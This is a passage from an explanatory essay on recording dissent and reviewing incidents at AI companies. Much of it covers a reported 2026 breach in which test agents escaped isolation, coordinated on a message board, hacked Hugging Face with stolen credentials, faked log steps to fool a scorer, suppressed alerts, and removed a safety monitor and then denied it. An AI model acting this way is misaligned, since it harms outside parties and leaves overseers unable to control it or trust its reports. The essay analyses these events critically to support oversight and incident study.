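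A proper record might also have strengthened the engineers' case. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. Some damage had occurred at 75°F as well as at 53°F, so the link with temperature looked weak. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage to the O-rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If the seven damaged flights had been a random selection of the 24, the chance that they would include the four coldest is

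$$\binom{20}{3}\Big/\binom{24}{7} \approx 0.003$$

or about 1 in 300. The engineers had only hours to prepare, and a form would not have given them more time. But a form that asked for evidence on both sides could have prompted someone to look up the undamaged flights.

### Formal dissent at three US agencies

At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, an employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion". It goes through these steps:

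1. The employee writes down the disputed position, the reasons for disagreeing and the possible consequences.
2. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, one of whom it can choose from names the employee suggests.
3. The panel studies the case and reports to a senior manager.
4. The manager decides and explains the decision in writing.
5. The employee can appeal to a higher official, usually the agency's executive director.

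In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure to argue that the reactors should not run until their owner had shown they could withstand the shaking that nearby faults might cause. The panel disagreed, and in September 2014 the executive director rejected his appeal. The NRC published the file, which includes both sides' arguments.

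NASA introduced its dissent procedure after losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. During the flight, engineers had asked for pictures of possible damage to the shuttle's wing but never got them. Team members can now agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They take it to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal from there as far as the head of NASA. Writing the document together is a good idea because each side has to describe the other's position in a way the other accepts. It also takes time, which people often lack just before a launch.

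The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a board for scientific disputes, which mainly considers whether managers followed the right procedure and gave the dissenter a fair hearing. In 2016 it took up a dispute about eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys lose their muscles because they lack the protein dystrophin. FDA reviewers considered muscle from 12 patients, in whom 48 weeks of treatment had raised average dystrophin from 0.16 percent of the normal level to 0.44 percent. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, thought even this small increase was reasonably likely to help and decided to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, a senior official under her, thought the evidence was far too weak and appealed.

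The board's chair, Luciana Borio, largely shared Unger's view of the evidence. But the head of the FDA, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and the agency approved eteplirsen that September. It published the main documents of the dispute, including Unger's appeal and Califf's reasons, and required the manufacturer, Sarepta, to run another trial to confirm the benefit. Sarepta missed the 2021 deadline by years and could keep selling the drug in the meantime. A deadline for revisiting a decision therefore needs a consequence if it is missed. The FDA could have made the approval expire unless Sarepta reported on time, though patients would then have lost the drug because of the company's delay.

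### What an objection on file proves

All three procedures leave the decision with management, and in both the Peck and Unger cases management rejected the objection. The resulting files prove that someone raised a concern, on what date and with whom, so an official who signed a reply can't later claim that nobody mentioned the problem.

The files don't prove that the objector was right. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery before engineers had redesigned part of the foam insulation on its fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove the two officials wrong, since a shuttle with a 1 in 50 chance of destruction would usually return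 safely.

Their objection still helped define the decision. Everyone involved knew that Griffin was risking the vehicle and relying on the station to protect the crew. If the station had been unable to take the crew, the reason for going ahead would no longer have applied.

### Reporting broken rules at AI companies

AI companies have adopted more from whistleblowing than from these procedures. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. Staff can choose between recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

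Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, confirmed or not, and immediate notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation. According to its log of policy changes, it posted an expanded version of its reporting rules in March 2026 that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

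That informal route is useful because a breach isn't always obvious. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy with ones it considered better. It later admitted that one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first. An employee who noticed this might have hesitated to accuse anyone, but could have asked whether the change needed an amendment.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, pointed out in an analysis of Anthropic's reporting rules that they cover only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI added that, according to Anthropic, other, unpublished policies dealt with other misconduct. An engineer who thinks the company followed every rule and still made a bad decision has no breach to report. The engineer can raise the objection in the internal feedback on a Risk Report, and that feedback reaches the board, but the policy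 doesn't require the executives to answer the objection.

The policy is more explicit about disagreement from external reviewers. In a full external review, the reviewer has to say whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims and why, recommend ways to reduce the risks, and say whether any passage that Anthropic cut from the public version matters to the disagreement. This records the disagreement well, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to reply or set a date for returning to the question.

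### Protection for people who speak up

OpenAI changed its rules on speaking up in 2024. In May, the company removed clauses that required employees to remain silent and allowed it to take back their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In June, seven former and four current employees signed an open letter to the industry. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* reports that they asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, an end to agreements against criticising the company, and freedom to tell the public about risks without retaliation. In October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which offers staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation.

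California's SB 53 has given some of these protections legal force since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

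The monthly update is a good rule, because people who hear nothing may assume that nobody is investigating. But a catastrophic risk under the act involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage. The concerns of the testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off in April 2025 would almost certainly not have met that threshold.

SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them, but it does not list outside evaluators as recipients. The omission matters given that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they accused the company of punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI had told him it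 no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or the three researchers it dismissed are right. Most of the researchers' former colleagues can't either, and they may keep quiet to be safe. The researchers warned that their dismissal was already having this effect. OpenAI could reduce it by publishing examples of what staff may discuss with an outside evaluator.

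### METR's 17 recommendations

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it fine-tuned the model for dangerous uses to estimate how much harm an attacker could do with it. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of which it classed as highly urgent. OpenAI told METR which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and METR considered one more partly addressed, which probably explains the difference.

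The unresolved recommendation was METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model "High" risk. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The fourth, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions, and a better score on it might have decided the classification. OpenAI replied to METR that it judged the evidence as a whole. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share the numbers, its reasons for choosing them or how it had registered them.

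This exchange shows what METR asked for, what OpenAI did about it and which question remained open, which is most of what a dispute record needs. The two sides did not set a date for returning to that question, and METR could only say it hoped OpenAI would open its thresholds to outside scrutiny.

OpenAI also had too much control over the record. It limited the review to suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. METR had used those differences to discuss OpenAI's response on the point they still disputed. One party to a dispute shouldn't be able to edit the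 other's account of it, except to remove secrets.

### Disputes between OpenAI and its assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists dispute resolution among the protocols for the outside assessors who began work in late 2026. One of them, the nonprofit lab Transluce, describes the steps for its own pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce first raises a disagreement about access, redactions or other conditions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the disagreement to OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can approach the committee directly if that doesn't resolve it.

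The committee will also get Transluce's full, unredacted findings, including results on internal-only models that Transluce can't publish, so it can compare them with the public version. OpenAI still decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research's public complaint about its narrow access shows why such a list is useful. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports the reply from Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. He said that Apollo's Alex Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that Apollo could ask for more, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during talks. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI blocked Apollo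 or Apollo went public before the negotiations finished. A dated list of requests and answers would settle most of this without revealing secrets about the models.

### Does dissent improve decisions?

In a 2006 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three people to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the group could find the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite almost never succeeded. Groups that began with different favourites did significantly better, even when nobody had started with the right one, and better still when one member had. Disagreement made the members discuss more of the information that only one of them had.

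The experiment resembles a release review, where one person may know the test results, another how the model was trained, and a third what users have complained about. But the experiment's members could reach the correct answer by talking, whereas the reviewers may all lack the crucial fact.

Assigned dissent seems to work less well than sincere dissent. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, a sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking than a person assigned to argue the other side. The assigned role could even lead people to think up more support for what they already believed. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan to assign someone to write a dissent on each training safety case. Choosing a person who already has doubts, if there is one, would be better.

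Evidence from working teams is less encouraging. A 2012 review by Frank de Wit and colleagues combined 116 studies of conflict in groups and found no overall link between disagreement about the task and performance. The link was more positive in top management teams and when disagreement about the task did not come with personal conflict. These are correlations, so poor performance may be causing some of the disagreement. The research as a whole supports asking people for their real views before a discussion and keeping the argument on the evidence. It doesn't show that recording the disagreement afterwards improves anything, because the experiments didn't test that.

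### Will people write less?

The strongest argument against keeping detailed records is that people may stop writing down their doubts. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other (a process called discovery), so a company's lawyers may advise staff to raise concerns by telephone. The worry is reasonable, given how many lawsuits and investigations AI companies face.

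In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed, and the committee agreed to publish them after about five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found signs of greater conformity, but they found that inexperienced members came better prepared, and judged the overall effect to be positive. So a five-year delay doesn't remove the pressure to conform, though people may argue more carefully when they expect others to read their words.

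Legal protection may help more than delay does. Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organisations under a federal law that generally keeps these analyses out of court. The original medical records remain available, so a hospital can't hide the facts by sending those records too. In aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

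A similar law for AI could keep the objector's analysis out of court for a few years, while still letting courts see the test results, the approval and the approver's name. Regulators should be able to read the whole file immediately. Complete secrecy would go too far, because the objection may be the only evidence that the company knew of a danger before anyone was harmed.

Companies can't avoid a record of disagreement by discouraging formal objections, because staff will still write to each other on Slack. An employee's worried message that nobody answered looks worse in court than a formal objection with a careful reply, even if the company had good reasons for going ahead.

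### Scoring objections against events

A company that keeps dispute records can eventually find out whether its reviewers' objections predict failures. It has to count the changes that went well, not just the famous failures. If reviewers object to one change in five, about a fifth of failures will have an earlier objection on file even if the objections are no better than chance.

Suppose a company approves 190 changes in a year, ten of them over an objection. Three of those ten (30 percent) later cause the harm that the objector predicted, while nine of the other 180 (5 percent) cause some serious harm. If objections were unrelated to failure and every change had a 5 percent chance of failing, three or more of the ten would fail in only about one year in 90. The objections therefore seem informative, and the approvers should probably have listened to them more often. But nine of the 12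 failures drew no objection, so this company would gain more from finding faults earlier than from settling disputes better.

If both sides write down a probability, the company can also compare their judgement. One common measure is the Brier score,

$$(p-o)^2$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Say that in ten disputes the objector always put the chance of harm at 30 percent and the approver at 5 percent. Their average scores depend on how many of the ten changes go wrong:

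| Changes that go wrong | Objector's score | Approver's score |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Three of ten | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Ten disputes are too few for a firm verdict, and a company may need several years to collect enough. It also never learns what would have happened if it had made the changes it stopped. It can partly make up for this by testing a rejected model for the predicted harm in an isolated environment, though some harms appear only among real users.

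If managers used the scores to rate individual employees, people would object only when they were nearly sure. That would do damage, because an engineer who sees a 10 percent chance of a disaster should speak up.

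## Reviews after something has gone wrong

When a change does harm, a dispute record can show who foresaw it, but someone still has to find out how it happened. After a failure, a post-event review investigates what happened, why, and what should change. The investigators preserve the logs, reconstruct the timeline, separate the trigger from the conditions that made the failure possible, and test their explanation. They then assign corrections and later check that these worked.

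OpenAI did a short review of this kind after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users. Its review of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much larger. Outsiders also investigated the breach, so readers can compare their findings with OpenAI's.

### The breach

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and a research model it never intended to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking in its products and relied on isolation instead. It intended each agent, a separate copy of a model, to have no open internet access and no contact with the others.

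OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the isolation failed. From 8 July, agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they used these to break into parts of the company's live systems. They gained administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

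Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, and it told the public a day later.

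### Preserving the logs

Investigators need records that the system under investigation could not have changed. At OpenAI they did not fully have them.

Working at OpenAI's offices, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour, separately from the two groups' pilot review of OpenAI's safeguards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many agents had tried to falsify records of their actions to fool the test's automated scorer. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained a faked step, showing a different command from the one the agent had run. All the fakes they found were small, obvious trials, but better fakes would have been harder to find.

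OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the outsiders' finding, unless the two groups meant different logs or attempts. The outsiders hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published, so they couldn't address its claim.

OpenAI copied the main record of the agents' messages to each other on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the systems that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. A company can avoid this doubt by continuously copying its logs to a place that the models under test can't reach.

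When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company instead ran an open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on its own hardware and rebuilt a timeline of around 17,600 events. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Few companies would think to set up such a model before they need it.

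### Where the timeline starts

OpenAI's report includes several occasions before the breach when somebody noticed part of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Not stated |
| 27 June | A security alert led to an ExploitGym run | Let the run continue |
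| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Took it offline, closed the known routes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped ExploitGym and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The starting date of a review largely determines which cause the reviewer will find. If the timeline begins on 8 July, the cause is an unknown flaw in another company's software. If it begins on 27 June, the cause is a decision to let a suspicious test continue. A timeline that begins in May points to training, when agents first discovered that they could get round the limits on them. OpenAI's own report goes back to April, but OpenAI set a starting date of 26 June for the outside reviewers, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later.

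Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. That is true, but warnings are easier to recognise when the outcome is known. This is hindsight bias, and experts have a closely related problem when they judge other people's work. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in cases where a patient had been harmed. Some read the real outcome, and others read the same case with a more or less serious injury. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points.

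The decision of 27 June deserves some allowance for this. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so suspicious network activity by an agent taking it may have looked routine. Before blaming the person on call, a fair reviewer would ask how many similar alerts had been false alarms, but OpenAI did not publish a count.

Resuming the tests on 7 July is much harder to defend, because two days earlier responders had found that agents had really broken into an internal service. OpenAI explained that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. But another team had seen such messages, and unauthorised internet access, in May. The company already had some of the knowledge that could have prevented the breach, but nobody had combined it.

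### What the two investigations found

OpenAI and the outsiders published on the same day, 26 August. METR and Redwood produced one joint report.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July |
| Evidence | Its systems, security logs and records of training | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, all supplied by OpenAI |
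| Time | About five weeks | Six days on site |
| Main questions | How the agents got out, how training contributed, what to fix | What the agents did and why, how they cooperated, what they concealed |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

They agree on the main events. Both found that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat, that the agents had cooperated through an improvised message board, and that the agents had been trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

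Wijk and colleagues supplied much of the detail about the cooperation. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the group.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that they were trying to find or steal the solutions, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to generate the code that proves a task complete, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a code obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face largely to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

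The choice of correction depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were trying to get the answers, better protection of the answers would help. If many of them were stuck on an impossible task and trying to fool the scorer, letting an agent report that a task is impossible without being marked as failing would be more useful. I would give more weight here to the outsiders' account because they traced individual agents' messages and reasoning, though they acknowledged that they had not read most of the material themselves.

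The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, most of which were too long for a person to read in the time available. About 5 percent of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. A second analysis by another developer's model, run on OpenAI's own computers, would have been useful.

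The investigation improved because the outside researchers kept asking for more data. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. The researchers also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting choices, though they stood by their conclusions.

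OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings. But METR and Redwood had no remit to check OpenAI's report, the effectiveness of its safeguards or its planned corrections. OpenAI's explanation of how training led to the breach therefore rests mainly on its own analysis.

### Trigger and conditions

A trigger starts a failure, while contributing conditions make it possible or more likely. The previously unknown software flaw that let agents out on 8 July was a trigger. It is a convenient place to end a review because the flaw is in another company's product and has an obvious fix.

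OpenAI had already tried that kind of fix. On 5 and 6 July it closed the routes that agents had been using, but by 8 July they had found another. Capable agents could keep finding new flaws as long as they had a strong reason to get out and a shared service to attack.

Impossible tasks were probably one source of that reason. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

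$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The ratio doesn't prove that impossibility alone caused the cheating, because agents with hard tasks also tend to work for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board. It is also unclear how many tasks were truly impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers of 30 to 40 percent, well above the share that no model had solved. Some of the recorded solutions may have used a different flaw from the intended one.

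OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for breaking out of the limits of a task, which made such behaviour more likely later. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the rate of unauthorised probing rose over time.

OpenAI nevertheless called the breach the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Even if the exact combination in July was rare, OpenAI's own evidence suggests that its main elements were not. Several of its researchers told the outsiders that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May.

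### Testing the explanation

A reviewer can test a suspected cause by changing it and seeing whether the failure goes away. OpenAI tested one condition this way. It built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, then gave the model the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attempts fell by a factor of more than 100.

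This is good evidence that a model's surroundings strongly affect its behaviour. It doesn't show which part of the surroundings made the difference, or that the same instructions would restrain hundreds of agents that were encouraging each other. Repeating the July events with the main research model had also become difficult. OpenAI had shut off access to the model and told the outsiders that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it took away the investigators' best way to test an explanation.

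OpenAI also wrote that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But staff expanded that monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so this result is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour.

METR had outlined a broader kind of investigation in July. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. In six days on site, investigators established much of what the agents did, but not where the behaviour came from.

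### Did the corrections hold?

By late August, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym, shut down the research models involved and cut off research workloads from the package service. Its longer plan covered isolation, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Some corrections, such as requiring risky code to run only inside isolated virtual machines, depend little on individual diligence. OpenAI was still "developing" others, including a tool to stop tests across the company and a framework for deciding which behaviour staff must escalate. The published plan has no completion dates or named owners for these, so outsiders can't tell when one is late.

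On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published the plan, the DNS fault gave a model in training a way onto the internet. The fault was new, but in both July and September, isolation depended on a supporting service that offered a way out. OpenAI had identified this weakness in August and promised to close such routes, although it may not have finished the work by September.

By September, OpenAI had improved its response to incidents more than its isolation of the tests. In early July, it repaired the package service and resumed cyber tests two days after discovering the break-in. The September pause lasted 11 days.

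The monitoring failed in a different way in October, when agents weakened it themselves. Monitoring is a poor correction if the agents it watches can turn it off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that on 3 October an agent told not to send Slack messages also suppressed security alerts. Three days later another agent removed a safety monitor while copying code, then incorrectly denied it. OpenAI did not class either incident as most severe, but it had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

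OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, rather than blaming badly worded instructions and closing the case. It began testing whether its models tend to look for excuses to avoid monitoring. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) adds that the company promised more reviews and stricter safety requirements. By contrast, after Grok's failure in May 2025, xAI concentrated on edits to the system prompt, and the next failure came through other code.

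A short period without a serious escape is weak evidence that a correction worked. Suppose that serious escapes happen at random about once every two months. Even if a correction does nothing, the chance of a month without one is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61 percent. The chance of six months without one is about 5 percent. A company that needs to know sooner whether its corrections worked has to attack them, as OpenAI planned to do with its models.

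### When engineers can reproduce the fault

Engineers can establish what caused a failure much more easily when they can reproduce the failure. In September 2025, Anthropic published a review of three infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse for some users over the previous weeks.

One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. In early August it affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change on 29 August raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. Another fault made the model occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a bug in a compiler (software that translates code for the hardware to run), sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word.

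The faults overlapped and had different effects on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had noticed problems.

Once the engineers suspected the compiler, they could write a small program that reproduced the bug and replace the faulty operation with an exact one. This was still awkward because the bug came and went with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running. But they could test their explanation directly, which nobody could do with 1,200 agents that had influenced each other over several days.

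Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks of its live systems. In April 2026, it published another review after users complained about Claude Code, its programming tool. It again found three overlapping causes: a lower default setting for reasoning, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to give shorter answers. Engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure their effect and found that the instruction caused a 3 percent drop on one evaluation.

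The technical causes in 2025 and 2026 were unrelated, but in both years users noticed the decline before Anthropic confirmed it through testing. A review can therefore explain each fault correctly without helping the company detect the next one sooner.

### Why debriefs work better than hospital investigations

Findings differ widely on whether such reviews improve later performance, but two meta-analyses found a benefit. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that teams and individuals who discussed their performance after a task did better than those who didn't, by 0.67 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person or team in the group that held these discussions would beat about 75 percent of those in the group that didn't. Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a somewhat larger effect, 0.79 standard deviations, across 61 studies.

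Hospitals have had less encouraging results with root cause analysis, a formal investigation of why a patient came to harm. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 of these investigations over eight years at one American academic medical centre. Several types of event happened again despite repeated investigations. Training was the most common of the 731 proposed solutions, at 20 percent, followed by process changes and reminders of existing policy.

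Training and reminders are weak corrections because they depend on people remembering them under pressure. Redesigning a connector so that nobody can attach the wrong tube is a stronger correction. In a 2018 study of hospitals in Victoria, Australia, Hibbert and colleagues rated only 8 percent of 1,137 recommendations as strong, meaning likely to be effective and to last.

The two kinds of research also measure different things. In a typical debrief study, the people who discuss a task soon repeat it or do a similar one, so they can apply the lesson themselves. A hospital investigator usually has to persuade other people to change, and the next patient may be harmed years later under different staff. Kellogg and colleagues also had no comparison group, which debrief studies normally have, so they couldn't tell whether the same events would have happened more often without the investigations.

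OpenAI's incident responders can expect benefits like those in the debrief studies if they regularly practise stopping a suspicious test and discuss each attempt. Changing how the company trains its models is more like the hospital problem, because the investigators depend on other teams and the next failure may look different.

### Legal duties to report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act limits the term to harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury resulting from theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. Such deception counts only if it happens outside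 a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to the breach, and that state senator Scott Wiener thought narrowing the law was a mistake. His earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

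According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to also require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would be useful because a reporting deadline begins only when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI discovered its part in the breach a week after the attack had ended.

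The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its Code of Practice gives them five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and ten days to report an incident in which someone has died. Providers also have to describe the causes as far as they know them, send updates until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report. These requirements are closer to a post-event review than California's short notice is. It is less clear how the reporting duty applies to an unreleased model under test, which most of the agents in the breach were using.

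Prosecutors can also intervene when no reporting duty applies. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a letter in which a group of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant documents and protect employees from retaliation.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the breach. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its testing, misled the public about its safety and created a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that agents had been escaping. The state wants court-ordered changes and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Broadband Breakfast's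 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks civil penalties of \$2,500 for each violation.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously, had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, and would continue to work with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

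Bonta called the breach one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. Still, if the figure is right, it is further evidence against OpenAI's description of the breach as a rare confluence.

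The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state also alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable". That allegation is easy to make in hindsight. It is strongest for the period after 5 July, when responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and weaker for the ambiguous alert of 27 June. If the case reaches the evidence stage, the state can demand documents that METR and Redwood had no remit to examine, including any record of who allowed the tests to resume on 7 July and what they knew.

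## Whether review before a change prevents harm

Counting the harmful changes that review missed doesn't show how much harm it prevented. Millions of people could see the result when OpenAI's review let through a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but hardly anyone would have known if the same review had stopped a worse version a month earlier. Counting rejected changes doesn't show how much harm was prevented either, because reviewers rarely find out what those changes would have done.

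### Why simple comparisons mislead

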